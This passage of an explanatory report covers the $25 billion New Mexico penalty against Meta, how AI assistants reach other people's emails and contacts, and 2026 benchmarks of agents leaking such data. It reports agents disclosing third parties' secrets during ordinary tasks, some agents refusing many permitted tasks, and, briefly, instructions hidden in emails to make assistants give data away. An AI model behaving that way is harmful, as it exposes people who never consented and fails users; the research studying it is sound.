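Different ways of counting would have given very different limits:

| What counts as one violation | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each deceptive statement | 26 | $130,000 |
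| Each Facebook user in the state | 1,386,648 | $6.9 billion |
| Each resident | 2,100,000 | $10.5 billion |
| Each statement, for each person it could have reached | 43,899,720 | $219.5 billion |

Neither extreme is a sensible measure of the wrong. A maximum penalty of $130,000 would be trivial for a company with more than $200 billion in annual revenue, while $219.5 billion is more than a year of that revenue. The legislature set the $5,000 limit decades ago, and the law's wording gives little guidance on how to count violations when a whole state could have read the statement.

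### Why the judge chose $25 billion

New Mexico asked for $35 billion to $40 billion and argued that Meta would change only if its share price suffered. Meta argued for no more than $3.45 billion. On 21 October 2026 Mathew set a penalty between those amounts, equal to about $570 per violation and 11% of the maximum. The FTC's 2019 penalty came to $5.56 per violation, although the FTC counted actual page views.

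Mathew justified a large penalty by citing the scale, length, repetition and willfulness of the violations. The statements spanned more than 11 years, and he found that Facebook kept making them after its employees had warned that it couldn't keep its promises. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that Mathew quoted a private email in which Zuckerberg discussed letting people change their privacy settings and added, "but obviously don't encourage it."

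Mathew also found that Zuckerberg, Sandberg and other leaders had a deliberate strategy to mislead consumers. They oversaw the preparation of a "song sheet" to coordinate the company's public answers. The song sheet is damaging because he also found that Zuckerberg knew the answers were deceptive, and that the company took advantage of users' inability to check them. A shared script would prove little by itself, since such scripts are normal in public relations.

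The findings about notification are most relevant to people like Omar. After the scandal, Facebook promised to tell users when an app had misused their data. Mathew found that it had notified the users of only two apps out of thousands, while apps connected to misuse had handled data from at least 1.1 million New Mexicans, about half the state's population. Most of them would have had no way to find out on their own.

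The judgment carries 15% annual interest, about $10.3 million a day, until Meta pays. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expects an appeal to take three or four years. If the penalty survived in full and the interest didn't compound, Meta would owe between $36 billion and $40 billion by then. Torrez said the money would go to school construction and other public building projects, so affected friends in New Mexico would receive none of it directly.

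### Meta's appeal

Meta said on the day of the judgment that it would appeal, but no ruling on an appeal has followed. Mathew postponed a decision on the state's request for an independent monitor to supervise the company and asked both sides for further written arguments.

The company's public defense is that the lawsuit "seeks to impose a tax on speech". Its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said the state was trying to enforce new rules about what people can say online. This is a weak defense of promises about privacy, because the First Amendment doesn't protect false advertising, and a company that tells customers they control their data is describing its product.

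The argument is stronger for some of the other statements. A newspaper article in which an executive discusses misinformation is partly a contribution to a political debate. In 2003 the Supreme Court considered a case about Nike's statements on working conditions in its factories, but dismissed it without deciding how far a company's public defense of its own conduct counts as advertising.

Meta also argued that New Mexico never proved that any resident had seen the statements, relied on them or suffered harm. The point about who saw the statements is a serious challenge to the count. ABC News reported that Meta's lawyers said in closing that the state had found only one other data breach in five years of gathering evidence. The number of breaches doesn't answer a claim about what Facebook told people, and poor records would make other cases hard to find.

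Legal experts quoted by Knauth and Novak Jones (2026), in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*, agreed. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, said the most vulnerable part of the judgment was the lack of proof that a particular person saw a statement. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University objected to counting the same person repeatedly and asked how many times one company can dupe someone.

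New Mexico's best answer is that the law covers a statement that "may, tends to or does" deceive, so the state didn't have to prove that anyone believed it. However, that wording doesn't settle how many times a statement broke the law. A billboard with a false claim is deceptive even if nobody drives past, but it would be strange to fine the advertiser once for every licensed driver in the state.

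The size of the reduction gives Mathew's award some protection on appeal. At the legal maximum per violation, $25 billion requires only 5 million violations, so the award would stay within the limit even if an appeals court accepted that only about 12% of the potential audience saw each statement. If the court allowed only one violation per Facebook user, the maximum would fall to $6.9 billion and the award would have to be reduced.

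Meta can also argue that the penalty violates constitutional limits on excessive fines. Courts ask whether a fine is grossly out of proportion to the offense, and $25 billion is about $12,000 for every resident of New Mexico. Daryl Lim of Penn State pointed out that a large total isn't enough to overturn a fine when the law allows a separate penalty for each willful violation. Still, Meta has a good chance of getting the amount reduced, even if it can't overturn the finding that it deceived people.

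### Why the case was about statements

New Mexico could show that Facebook deceived people by comparing a public statement, which was easy to find, with internal documents that contradicted it, including emails that showed what executives knew. The state didn't need to identify which developer had Omar's likes or what happened to them later.

A claim about the transfer itself is harder to prove. Lawyers have to show that a particular person's data went to a particular company without permission, and that a law forbids the transfer. Facebook's records often couldn't establish the first point. On the second, no general federal privacy law applied to Facebook, and the narrower laws fit friends' data poorly.

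The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts when an online service may disclose the contents of its users' communications, but it allows disclosure with the consent of either the sender or a recipient. If Omar sent Ruth a private message, her permission would be enough. Congress wrote that rule for email, where it is reasonable to let recipients share what they receive. But the rule gives senders little protection when an app collects messages from thousands of inboxes.

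In *Meta's $25B Fine Left Out Accountability for Harm From the Cambridge Analytica*, propaganda researcher Emma Briant (2026) criticizes the result in New Mexico. She writes that the penalty was for Facebook's misleading statements, not for harm from the way others used the data. She argues that Meta has largely escaped accountability for the political exploitation of the data and is trying to prevent further scrutiny.

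Briant is right about what the judgment covers. The jury decided whether Facebook had misled people. It didn't have to determine how political campaigns had used the profiles or whether the ads had affected anyone. The multistate release also makes another state lawsuit less likely, and a lawsuit is one of the few ways to force a company to hand over internal documents.

A penalty for political harm would have needed evidence that nobody has produced. The ICO had Cambridge Analytica's servers but couldn't tell which of Kogan's data, if any, was used in a particular part of a campaign. Facebook was also the wrong defendant for some questions about political harm, because Cambridge Analytica and its clients chose the ads. A public inquiry with access to all of their records would have been better suited to those questions than a consumer-protection trial.

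A deception case has the same limitation for affected friends as the FTC's 2012 order. If Facebook had told everyone plainly that their friends' apps could take their likes, the state would have had a much weaker case, and Ruth's quiz could still have collected Omar's data.

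## How AI assistants reach contacts, messages and friend networks

An AI assistant is a product that uses a language model to answer questions and carry out tasks for a user. If Ruth wants one to sort her email or arrange a dinner, it has to read what other people wrote to her or told her. She can give an assistant this access in four ways: by connecting it to her email, calendar and contacts; by uploading her address book; by letting it operate her screen or browser; or by using one inside a social network that already has her friend list.

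Most public information about what happens to the data comes from the companies' own help pages and privacy notices. Outsiders can rarely check these policy statements, which change often. Google updated its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), which covers its AI assistant, on 10 August and again on 26 October.

### Connecting email, calendars and contacts

A connector is a link that lets an assistant read from or act in another service. OpenAI calls these links "apps" in ChatGPT. Going by OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, setting one up for Gmail works roughly like this:

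1. Ruth opens ChatGPT's settings, selects the app and presses "Connect".
2. She signs in to Google, which shows her the permissions ChatGPT wants. She accepts.
3. Google gives ChatGPT an access token, much as Facebook gave one to Ruth's quiz.
4. When Ruth asks about a trip, ChatGPT uses the token to search her mail. The passages it finds go to OpenAI and become part of the conversation.

OpenAI's *在 ChatGPT 中使用 Google 應用程式*, a Chinese edition of its help page on Google apps from mid-2026, lists the permissions. The main ones for personal information are:

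- `gmail.modify`: read, write and send email
- `calendar.events`: view and edit events on all of the user's calendars
- `contacts.readonly`: read saved contacts
- `contacts.other.readonly`: read details of people whom Google saved automatically because the user had been in touch with them

Omar could therefore be among the contacts ChatGPT can read even if Ruth never saved his address.

ChatGPT's default setting is "Allow low-risk actions", under which sensitive actions may still need Ruth's approval. She can switch to "Always ask", which changes when ChatGPT asks for her approval, but it can still reach everything she agreed to in step 2.

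Since 28 August 2026, people on most paid ChatGPT plans have been able to connect several Google accounts and search them in one conversation, according to Notebookcheck. Eligible users can also set up a task that runs whenever a new email arrives, so ChatGPT may process a message before the recipient has read it.

The data can also leave OpenAI. ChatGPT may use what it finds in a connected app to write a web search, and OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* explains that it may share relevant parts of a conversation with other apps Ruth uses. For example, if she asks a design app for a party invitation, the app could receive details from her email.

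ChatGPT could once keep a synced, indexed copy of a person's Google data, a practice that resembled the copying under Graph API v1.0. OpenAI no longer offers this for individual accounts. An ordinary connection now retrieves data when a request or task needs it.

Google already stores Ruth's Gmail, so connecting it to Gemini doesn't send her messages to a new company, but it does put them to new uses. Google advertises insights about "your relationships, and people in your world". It explains in *About personalization with Connected Apps* that Gemini can infer Ruth's relationships to the people in her photos.

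Google connected Gemini to Google Contacts in June 2026. Gemini can find, add, edit and delete contacts and remind users of birthdays, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app adding new Google Contacts integration* (2026). Only English-speaking users in the United States who pay for Google's AI Ultra plan can use the connection for personalization.

The two companies' rules for this data are similar in outline:

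| | ChatGPT with Google apps | Gemini with Google apps |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Off until the user connects an app | Off until the user opts in |
| Memory | May save relevant details if Memory is on | May draw on contacts, emails and photos for personalization |
| Training | Not on data taken directly from Google apps, with three exceptions | Not directly on inboxes or contacts, but on summaries, excerpts and inferences |
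| Advertising | No ad targeting, with the same exceptions | Google doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads |
| After disconnecting | Chats and memories remain | Saved activity remains |
| After deleting a chat | OpenAI schedules deletion within 30 days, with legal and security exceptions | Google keeps chats that human reviewers have seen for up to three years |

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Bets on Personalized AI at Scale* reported the Gemini default when Gemini's personalization feature launched.

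Under the exceptions in the training row, OpenAI can train on connected Google data if Ruth submits the conversation as feedback, if she pastes the data in herself, or if it appears in ChatGPT's response. The last exception covers many ordinary uses, since people connect their email to get answers based on it. If ChatGPT tells Ruth that Omar is allergic to nuts, for example, OpenAI can train on that information. She can prevent this by turning off "Improve the model for everyone". OpenAI then won't train on app data, even when it appears in her conversations.

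OpenAI's general rule for other apps is looser. On personal plans, the company may train on information from connected apps if the same setting is on, although some apps have extra restrictions. ChatGPT can also connect to Apple's iCloud Mail and iCloud Calendar, both with a read-only contact search. The stricter published rule is for Google's services, so Omar's protection may depend on Ruth's email provider.

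Google also says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in the summaries and excerpts before training on them, but its wording leaves a large exception. If an email is short, like a two-line message from Jess, or especially relevant to a request, the "summary" may be the whole email.

Ruth can stop Google from training on her future chats by turning off a setting called Keep Activity, as long as she doesn't send feedback. But as of August 2026, Gemini can't use Gmail or Google Calendar while that setting is off, so she has to choose between connecting her email and keeping it out of training. The choice is easier in ChatGPT, where the two settings are separate. Ruth's decision affects other people's messages as much as her own.

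Both companies have also expanded what their assistants remember. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources of memories. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to privacy policies, found that Google's October update added a statement that Gemini can remember specific facts across conversations. An assistant can therefore remember a fact about Omar after the conversation in which Ruth needed it.

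### Uploading an address book

An assistant can also use a phone's address book to help people find each other. ChatGPT has an optional feature for this, which supports services such as group chats. OpenAI (2026) described it to users in April as follows:

1. Ruth lets ChatGPT access the contacts on her phone.
2. Her phone sends the phone numbers to OpenAI, but not the names or email addresses.
3. OpenAI hashes each number, which means converting it into a code that is always the same for that number.
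4. It compares the codes with those of existing accounts and suggests people for Ruth to follow.
5. It deletes the contact list but may keep the codes, in case one of her contacts joins later.

OpenAI (2026) says in a separate explanation for people without accounts, published in February, that it stores the codes with the identity of the user who uploaded them. Suppose Omar has never used ChatGPT, but Ruth and Jess both upload his number. OpenAI then has the same code linked to both of their accounts, so it has a record that two of its users know the same person. Garcia's study of an old social network found that contact lists like these can help predict things about people who never joined.

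Hashing gives Omar limited protection. A ten-digit phone number has at most 10 billion possible values, so anyone who obtained the codes and knew the method could use a computer to hash every possible number and look for matches, unless OpenAI combines the numbers with a secret key. OpenAI doesn't specify in its two help articles whether it does.

OpenAI justifies the processing by its own and its users' legitimate interests, rather than by Omar's consent. It adds that he may be limited in exercising his privacy rights because the import takes only a few seconds. That is a poor reason, since the code for his number may remain long after the import ends. OpenAI does at least state a narrow purpose for using the numbers, which is to connect people, and neither article mentions training or advertising.

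Gemini's mobile apps use a wider range of phone data. When Ruth asks Gemini to call or message someone, it collects contact details and call and message logs from her phone to work out which person and which app she means. Gemini can send messages through her default apps or WhatsApp on Android. Unlike the Gmail connection, these features work even when Keep Activity is off.

Under its notice, Google may use information it collects through Gemini to improve its services, including AI models, subject to the user's settings. If Ruth also has a separate setting turned on that saves contacts from her devices to her Google account, Gemini can use those contacts whether or not she has connected Google Contacts for personalization.

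### Operating the screen or browser

Some assistants can use apps and websites much as a person would. Ruth opens a page or gives the assistant a task, and the assistant reads the screen, then clicks, scrolls or types. It doesn't need a connector for each service, because Ruth is already signed in.

Google had three versions of this as of August 2026:

- **Gemini in Chrome** reads the content and address of the current tab, along with any other tabs Ruth shares. Some of the content may not be visible to her.
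- **Screen automation on Android** takes screenshots while Gemini places an order or books a ride in an app. These can include anything the app shows.
- **Gemini Spark**, which is still in beta, can use a remote browser to complete tasks. It processes page content and the cookies that keep Ruth signed in to websites.

If Ruth has Keep Activity on, human reviewers look at the screenshots from Android apps, and Google uses them to improve its services. For Chrome, Google saves information from websites to her Gemini activity but logs the page content only temporarily. Spark requires Keep Activity to be on, and it can save files containing sensitive information from her connected apps on its remote computer. Deleting her Gemini activity doesn't delete those files or the remote browser's data, which she has to clear in Spark's settings.

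Google's promise not to use Gemini chats for ads doesn't cover all the data created when Gemini carries out a task. For example, if Ruth adds a present to her Google shopping cart through Gemini, Google saves the order to her Google Wallet and may use it for ads, depending on her settings there.

Browser access also weakens the restrictions that platforms placed on their APIs. Facebook now gives an app only the user's friends who also use that app, but this rule limits only what its servers return to developers. An assistant operating Ruth's signed-in browser could capture screenshots of any of Omar's birthday, posts and photos that she can see, even if he had every current protection against apps. Facebook could prevent this only if it detected the assistant and blocked it.

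However, the assistant can see only the pages it opens, so collecting the likes of 200 friends would take many page visits, and Ruth could watch and stop it. Google tells users to supervise Gemini closely because it may share data with third parties unexpectedly. This advice is sensible, but it makes Ruth responsible for protecting Omar's information while she is trying to save time.

### Assistants inside a social network

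When a social network runs its own assistant, users don't have to connect it to their accounts. Ruth signs in and asks a question, and the company decides which of its stored posts, messages and friendships the assistant may use. The data stays within the company or its affiliates, so there may be no outside developer to name on a permission screen.

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, found that X, whose assistant is Grok, opted in all its users by default to sharing their data for AI training. The data included public posts, interactions and voice inputs. A policy change in late 2024 also allowed sharing with outside collaborators. Users could turn the sharing off under "Privacy and safety", but doing so didn't remove their data from models already trained on it.

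Meta holds the social graph that Kogan's app collected data from. In October 2025, it announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to personalize content and ads in most countries. Meta also said that year that it didn't train its AI on private messages unless someone in the chat shared them with the AI. As with the quiz, Ruth's choice is enough under this rule, even when she shares a message that Omar wrote.

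Omar has more control here than in the other routes if he uses the network himself. On X, he can turn off training on his own posts. But that setting doesn't cover what Ruth posts about him, and deleting a chat with the assistant doesn't delete the record of friendships.

### Why a narrow task needs broad access

Ruth might want an app only to find flight confirmations in her email, but it would still have to request permission to read all of her messages. The Gmail permissions in Google's full published list differ mainly in the actions they allow, such as reading, sending and changing settings. One permission excludes the body of each message, and others work only while the user has an add-on open. None is limited to a particular sender, subject or date.

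Li, Tian and Jin (2026), in *OAuthHub*, measured the result in March 2026. They installed 62 apps that use Google data, most of them from Google's marketplace for work apps, and compared the permissions each app requested with what its advertised features needed. They found that 50 of the 62, or 81%, requested more than necessary. Some examples:

| App | What it needs | What it can access |
|---|---|---|
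| Uber's travel feature | Flight details | All emails and email settings |
| TripIt | Travel and hotel bookings | All emails and email settings |
| Doodle | Times when the user is free, and the ability to create events | All calendar events, with permission to edit them |
| Zoom | Meeting details and the ability to see or add contacts | Calendars and contacts, with permission to delete them |

The researchers couldn't see the code on the developers' servers, so they relied on descriptions to infer what most apps needed. Two of them labeled the apps independently, and a closer inspection of 11 apps gave consistent results. The researchers chose the apps for variety rather than at random, so 81% isn't an estimate for all apps. The gap is large enough that a few mislabeled apps wouldn't change the conclusion.

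Doodle's website received the titles and descriptions of calendar events but displayed only the times. In 2023 Google's documentation already included a narrower permission for seeing when someone is free or busy. But developers aren't always to blame for receiving more data than they need, because a provider can't create a permission for every possible task. Gmail would need to recognize flight confirmations before it could offer a permission for them, and the next developer might want only receipts.

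Facebook's old permissions were more specific than permission to read someone's email. A birthday calendar app could request `friends_birthday` without requesting likes, because Facebook stored birthdays separately. An email is free text, so a single message from a friend might mention her address, her health and a mutual friend's divorce.

Permissions also often last longer than apps need them. According to Li and colleagues, 43 of the 62 apps needed data only during setup or when the user did something, yet an access token usually lets a developer request data at any time. Most providers end an unused app's access only after six months.

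There is a better reason to give broad access to a general assistant than to Uber, because nobody knows in advance what Ruth will ask. She might want a flight number today and her sister's address tomorrow. But each request then runs with the access meant for all the others. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) point out in *Agents That Know Too Much* that a misdirected assistant can therefore reach far more data than its current task involves.

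### One request: a birthday dinner

Suppose Ruth has connected her email, calendar and contacts, and she types, "Plan a birthday dinner for my sister." Her sister is called Leah, and the dinner is a surprise. The assistant might do the following:

1. It searches her contacts for Leah's birthday and phone number.
2. It looks for a free evening in her calendar. Friday is taken, because Ruth is driving Tom to a hospital appointment.
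3. It searches her email for likely guests and what they eat. Omar has written that he is allergic to nuts. Jess has written that she is pregnant and isn't telling people yet.
4. It searches the web for restaurants and books one, giving Ruth's name and mentioning the allergy.
5. It drafts invitations to Omar and Jess for Ruth to approve.

| Person | What the assistant reads | Who asked them? |
|---|---|---|
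| Ruth | Her contacts, calendar and email | Google and the assistant |
| Leah | Birthday and phone number | Nobody |
| Omar | Allergy | Nobody |
| Jess | Pregnancy | Nobody |
| Tom | Hospital appointment | Nobody |

Leah, Omar, Jess and Tom are secondary subjects, meaning people other than the main subject who have information in the shared data. Asking all of them for permission first would be absurd, and asking Leah would spoil the surprise. They would also expect Ruth to do most of what the assistant does here. Leah would expect her sister to use her birthday to plan a party, and Omar told Ruth about his allergy so she would keep nuts out of his food.

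Tom and Jess have more reason to object. Tom isn't invited, and his appointment matters only because it makes Ruth busy. The assistant only needed to see that Friday was taken, but it also read the reason. Jess's pregnancy is relevant to the menu, but she told Ruth about it in confidence. If ChatGPT recommends a restaurant "because Jess is pregnant", the pregnancy is now in its response, where OpenAI's training exception applies. ChatGPT could also save it as a memory and bring it up when Ruth is planning something with Jess's colleagues.

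Google says that when Gemini summarizes an email from a contact for a user in Europe, its legal basis for handling the contact's data is legitimate interests. Google therefore doesn't need the contact's consent, but it still has to weigh their rights and reasonable expectations.

The design of AI assistants makes it hard for them to take into account the expectations of people other than the user. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that ended up involving other people. They found that developers usually organize an assistant's memory and permissions around a single user. The standard conversation format also has only one "user" role for human input. If Jess tells Ruth about a pregnancy and asks her to keep quiet, Ruth would remember the request, but her assistant may save the pregnancy as just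 another fact useful to Ruth.

### How this compares with Graph API v1.0

The closest comparison is between Ruth's quiz and an assistant that she has connected to her email, calendar and contacts:

| | Quiz under Graph API v1.0 | Connected AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who consents? | Ruth, while her friends' default settings allow the sharing | Ruth, and sometimes her employer's administrator |
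| Whose data move? | Ruth's and those of nearly all her friends | Ruth's and those of anyone in the material it retrieves |
| Who receives them? | An outside developer | The AI company, and any services it uses for the task |
| For what purpose? | The developer's, within Facebook's written rules | Ruth's request, plus personalization and sometimes training |
| What is copied? | Structured records for every friend | Passages in chats, along with memories and logs |
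| Who can check? | Facebook, which kept poor records | Ruth can review chats and memories, and the company has its own logs |

The assistant has a better reason to use the friends' data than Kogan did. It reads what Ruth may already read and uses it to do something she asked for, whereas Kogan wanted her friends' likes for a client she had never heard of. People have long let human assistants read their mail on similar terms. If an AI company kept the data only long enough to answer Ruth, its access would be much easier to defend than the quiz's.

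An assistant also collects less data per request than the quiz did. The quiz could collect the same fields about 200 friends in a few seconds, in a table ready to match with voter records. An assistant planning a dinner might read a dozen emails. OpenAI tells business customers that ChatGPT processes only the passages it retrieves from a file and doesn't attach the whole file to the conversation.

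But those dozen emails can reveal more than all of a person's likes, because a company had to infer private traits from likes, while Jess wrote that she was pregnant. People also choose their likes knowing that others may see them, whereas they often write an email for one reader.

Scale matters too, because a few companies run the most popular assistants. Suppose one in ten people independently connects their email to the same assistant. The assistant can read a conversation if either participant has connected, as with the apps that read Facebook messages, so it can reach 19% of conversations between two people. Someone with 20 regular correspondents has an 88% chance that at least one of them has connected. Kogan had to pay people to take his survey, but users connect their accounts to an assistant because it is useful to them.

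An assistant can have access to these conversations without collecting them or combining them across users. For example, it can answer Ruth without information about whether Jess also uses it. Address-book matching, by contrast, works only if the company recognizes the same phone number in different people's contacts.

Jess has less control in one respect than Facebook users had. Tom could turn off Facebook's app platform, but email has no standard setting for keeping AI assistants out. If Jess marks a message as off limits to them, she can't rely on Ruth's assistant to follow that instruction, and she may not know that Ruth has one.

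## How well AI assistants protect other people's information

While planning Leah's birthday dinner, Ruth's assistant read that Jess is pregnant. It could reasonably use that to choose a restaurant, but it shouldn't mention the pregnancy in Omar's invitation. Researchers have built tests of this kind of judgment, and most models they tested in 2026 did badly.

The tests mainly measure careless disclosure, in which a well-meaning user makes an ordinary request and the assistant includes something it should have left out. They mostly don't cover two other risks. Someone can hide instructions in an email or web page to trick an assistant into giving data away. The company behind the assistant can also lawfully keep or train on what the assistant reads, so a model could score perfectly and still leave Jess's pregnancy in a chat that OpenAI may use for training.

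### Building a test from contextual integrity

To score a model, researchers need to decide in advance what it should and shouldn't share. Most of them start from the five features of an information flow in Nissenbaum's contextual integrity. For Omar's invitation, they would be:

| Feature | In the example |
|---|---|
| Sender | Ruth, through her assistant |
| Recipient | Omar |
| Subject | Jess |
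| Type of information | A pregnancy |
| Terms | Jess told Ruth in confidence |

Changing one detail of the situation can change the right answer. If the assistant is writing to Jess herself, it can ask which dishes she is avoiding. A filter that blocked every mention of health would wrongly block that question.

The researchers then put the secret somewhere the model will come across it, make an ordinary request, and check the result against a list of details it must include and a list of details it must leave out. The invitation must include the date and the restaurant, and it must leave out the pregnancy. Without the first list, a model that wrote nothing would pass the test.

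Some tests only ask a model questions about a situation, which is easier than having it carry out a task, but the answers don't reliably show how it will act. For PrivacyLens, published in 2024, Yijia Shao and colleagues wrote 493 scenarios and had models both answer questions about them and take the final step in a simulated task. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models often acted differently from how they had answered, and that leading models of the time leaked private information in more than 25% of interactions. One likely reason is that asking a model whether to share a secret draws attention to the secret, while asking it to do a task such as writing an invitation doesn't.

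*AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) turned 389 of those scenarios into tasks with working email, calendar and chat software, where the models had to find the information themselves. Without added safeguards, the models' leak rates ranged from 33.4% of tasks (GPT-5.4) to 58.8% (DeepSeek V4 Pro). The setup differs too much from the original to compare these rates with the 2024 figure, but leaks were clearly still a problem.

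### Recognizing that data concern several people

Hussain and colleagues designed IDP-Bench specifically for interdependent privacy. They had a language model rewrite PrivacyLens scenarios so that each involved data about at least two people, such as a group photo, a contact list or meeting notes. They used 97 of the rewritten scenarios.

Each scenario is a short story followed by a vague instruction to share something. In the style of the test, Ruth might have photos from a weekend away with Jess and Tom, and want to post an update about her trip. The researchers removed the story's last sentence, which spelled out what sharing would reveal about the others, and asked nine questions at three levels:

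| Level | Question | Result for the eight models |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Understanding the situation | Who is sending the data? | Seven scored at least 88% |
| | What type of information is it? | All scored between 44% and 76% |
| | Who are the secondary subjects? | Seven scored below 74% |
| 2. Shared ownership | Do the data belong to several people? | Six scored above 90% |
| 3. Judgment | Would sharing be appropriate? | Five scored about 77% or less |

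Level 1 had four more questions, including what the data would reveal about the secondary subjects. The models answered five wordings of every question, and two language models graded the answers.

The models were much better at detecting that other people were involved than at identifying who they were. An assistant can't leave Jess out of an update if it hasn't identified her as someone the update affects. Larger models weren't consistently better at identifying these people. Among the six Qwen2.5 models, the one with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) identified secondary subjects more accurately than the one with 72 billion.

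The two largest Qwen models scored between 91% and 96% on whether sharing was appropriate, but only 61% to 73% on secondary subjects, so they often reached the right verdict without naming everyone it protected. They may still have understood the situation well enough, but the test can't rule out a general tendency to object to sharing. The correct answer was always "yes" on shared ownership and always "no" on sharing. A model that objected to all sharing would therefore have scored 100% on judgment, but it would have been useless to Ruth when she wanted to send Omar the restaurant's address.

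IDP-Bench has other limits. The remaining two models were from the Llama 3.1 family, so all eight were old by 2026. One of the eight also wrote the scenarios and served as one of the two graders. Hussain and colleagues didn't give the models any tools, so the benchmark tested their judgment rather than their behavior.

### Fifteen agents with access to personal apps

Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested behavior with a benchmark called AgentCIBench. They filled a set of apps with a fictional user's data, including a messenger, a calendar and a to-do list. They then gave 15 AI agents ordinary requests in 117 scenarios. An agent here is a model that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The scenarios covered three kinds of failure:

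| Failure | Example request | What the agent should leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Including something next to the right item | Send a colleague one marketing task from a to-do list | A fertility appointment on the same list |
| Sharing too much after a vague request | Give a manager a quick update on what's left to do | Therapy, a prescription and a rent dispute |
| Misjudging the recipient | Post a work update to the team in the user's usual voice | An IVF appointment mentioned in the family chat |

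In the main experiment, each agent received the contents of the apps as text and produced one message or other action. Twelve of the 15 agents leaked something in more than half of the scenarios, and the average leak rate was 67.9%.

An agent can keep its leakage low by refusing to do the task. Goel and Gurevych therefore also divided each agent's leakage by the share of scenarios it attempted. GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8% of all scenarios but refused 41.9% of them, so its rate when it attempted a task was 18.8 ÷ 58.1, or about 32%. Some of the results:

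| Agent | Completed the task | Leaked | Refused | Leaked when it attempted the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 41.9% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 46.2% | 15.4% | 54.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43.6% | 62.4% | 22.2% | 80.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.1% | 82.9% | 2.6% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

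The other nine were GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma 4 26B, Grok 4.3, Qwen 3.6 Max, Qwen 3.6 35B, MiniMax M2.7 and GLM 5.1.

Claude Opus 4.7 shows that an agent can be useful without leaking much. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the most tasks but also leaked the most, so someone choosing an assistant by how many tasks it completes could easily pick one that leaks other people's information.

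These percentages don't estimate how often assistants leak information in everyday use. Goel and Gurevych's automated search generated variations on ordinary requests and kept the ones on which three open models tended to finish the task but disclose something serious. They recommend reading the results as a ranking. Wang and Zhang's test gives that ranking some independent support, since GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro came in the same order there.

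The researchers also had the two Claude models operate the apps on screen in 50 scenarios. Most runs hit the 20-step limit before the agent produced anything. Opus leaked in 6 of the 14 runs that got far enough to count, and Sonnet in 8 of 10. The samples are too small for reliable rates, but they show that presenting the apps as text didn't cause the failures.

In one of these runs, the user wanted to tell a colleague, Nora, which to-do items remained. Opus sent her all 12, including the vet, the dry cleaner and an outside contact. It had followed the request literally, and a human assistant in a hurry might have done the same. Sonnet made a more serious mistake in another run by putting confidential personnel information about three people who reported to the user in a status update for a colleague.

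A mistake like Sonnet's would harm someone like Jess. But many of the secrets in AgentCIBench were the user's own, and the headline figures combine them with other people's. Ruth may notice if an assistant reveals her own therapy appointment, and she can stop using it. The test can't show whether agents are more or less careful with information about people who don't have that choice.

It also counts only what appears in the final message or action. An assistant that searched the web for "restaurants for pregnant friend Jess" and then wrote a discreet invitation would pass. Lahjouji and Colaco list search queries, requests to other tools, and stored memories among the places where an agent can leak data before it answers.

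### Newer models

Goel and Gurevych ran their main tests in May 2026 and later added two versions of GPT-5.6 released that July. These versions leaked information in 28.1% and 45.0% of the scenarios they attempted. The better result was only slightly below GPT-5.4's 32.4%. The new models had mostly stopped oversharing after vague requests, but they still often shared information that was unsuitable for the particular recipient.

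*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, October 2026), a larger test of more recent models, evaluated 12 agents on 936 tasks across 11 kinds of application. Each agent combined a model with the software that runs it. The lowest leakage rate was 32.5%, for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, and the highest was 94.4%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. The same model's leakage rate could vary by more than 10 percentage points depending on the software, so a model's score doesn't fully describe the product Ruth uses.

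In one example, a recruiter asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to send a hiring manager an update on a job candidate. The agent found the candidate's background check and included sensitive details that the manager didn't need. The candidate had no part in the request and would probably never see the message.

Guo and colleagues took more care than most to establish that a disclosure was wrong. They compared each scenario with a privacy policy or law, and had a language model judge it from the viewpoints of people with strict, moderate and relaxed attitudes to privacy. They kept an item on the protected list only if all three judgments agreed. They also made sure that the agent could complete each task without the protected items.

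But these tasks were also deliberately difficult. A model rewrote the requests to encourage oversharing, for instance by asking for a briefing that the recipient could understand without any other documents. Such requests are normal at work, but a test made up of them will produce more leaks than a typical week of email.

Repeating each task five times raised the leakage rate by 4 to 19 percentage points. If the attempts were independent, the increase would be much larger. An agent that leaked 32.5% of the time would leak at least once in five attempts on 86% of tasks (1 − 0.675⁵). The agents seem to have failed on largely the same tasks each time, so Ruth can't assume that an assistant's mistakes are rare accidents that will even out.

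The type of information made a large difference:

| Type of information | Average leakage |
|---|---|
| Credit card details | 17.1% |
| Social Security numbers | 29.4% |
| Booking details | 76.5% |
| Personal preferences | 84.7% |

Agents were much better at protecting information that is sensitive in almost any context. Omar's emails to Ruth probably don't include his credit card number, but they are full of his plans and preferences, most of which would do little harm if they leaked. However, a remark that looks just as ordinary can be a secret, as when Jess mentions that she isn't drinking at the moment.

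### How other people get drawn in

The tests so far mostly involve one user, one assistant and one message. Chen and colleagues looked more widely in their September 2026 review of 58 studies, and found five ways in which an assistant built for one person comes to involve others:

| Route | Example |
|---|---|
| Shared use | Ruth and Tom use the same account or talk to the same assistant |
| Contact on the user's behalf | Ruth's assistant arranges the dinner with Omar or his assistant |
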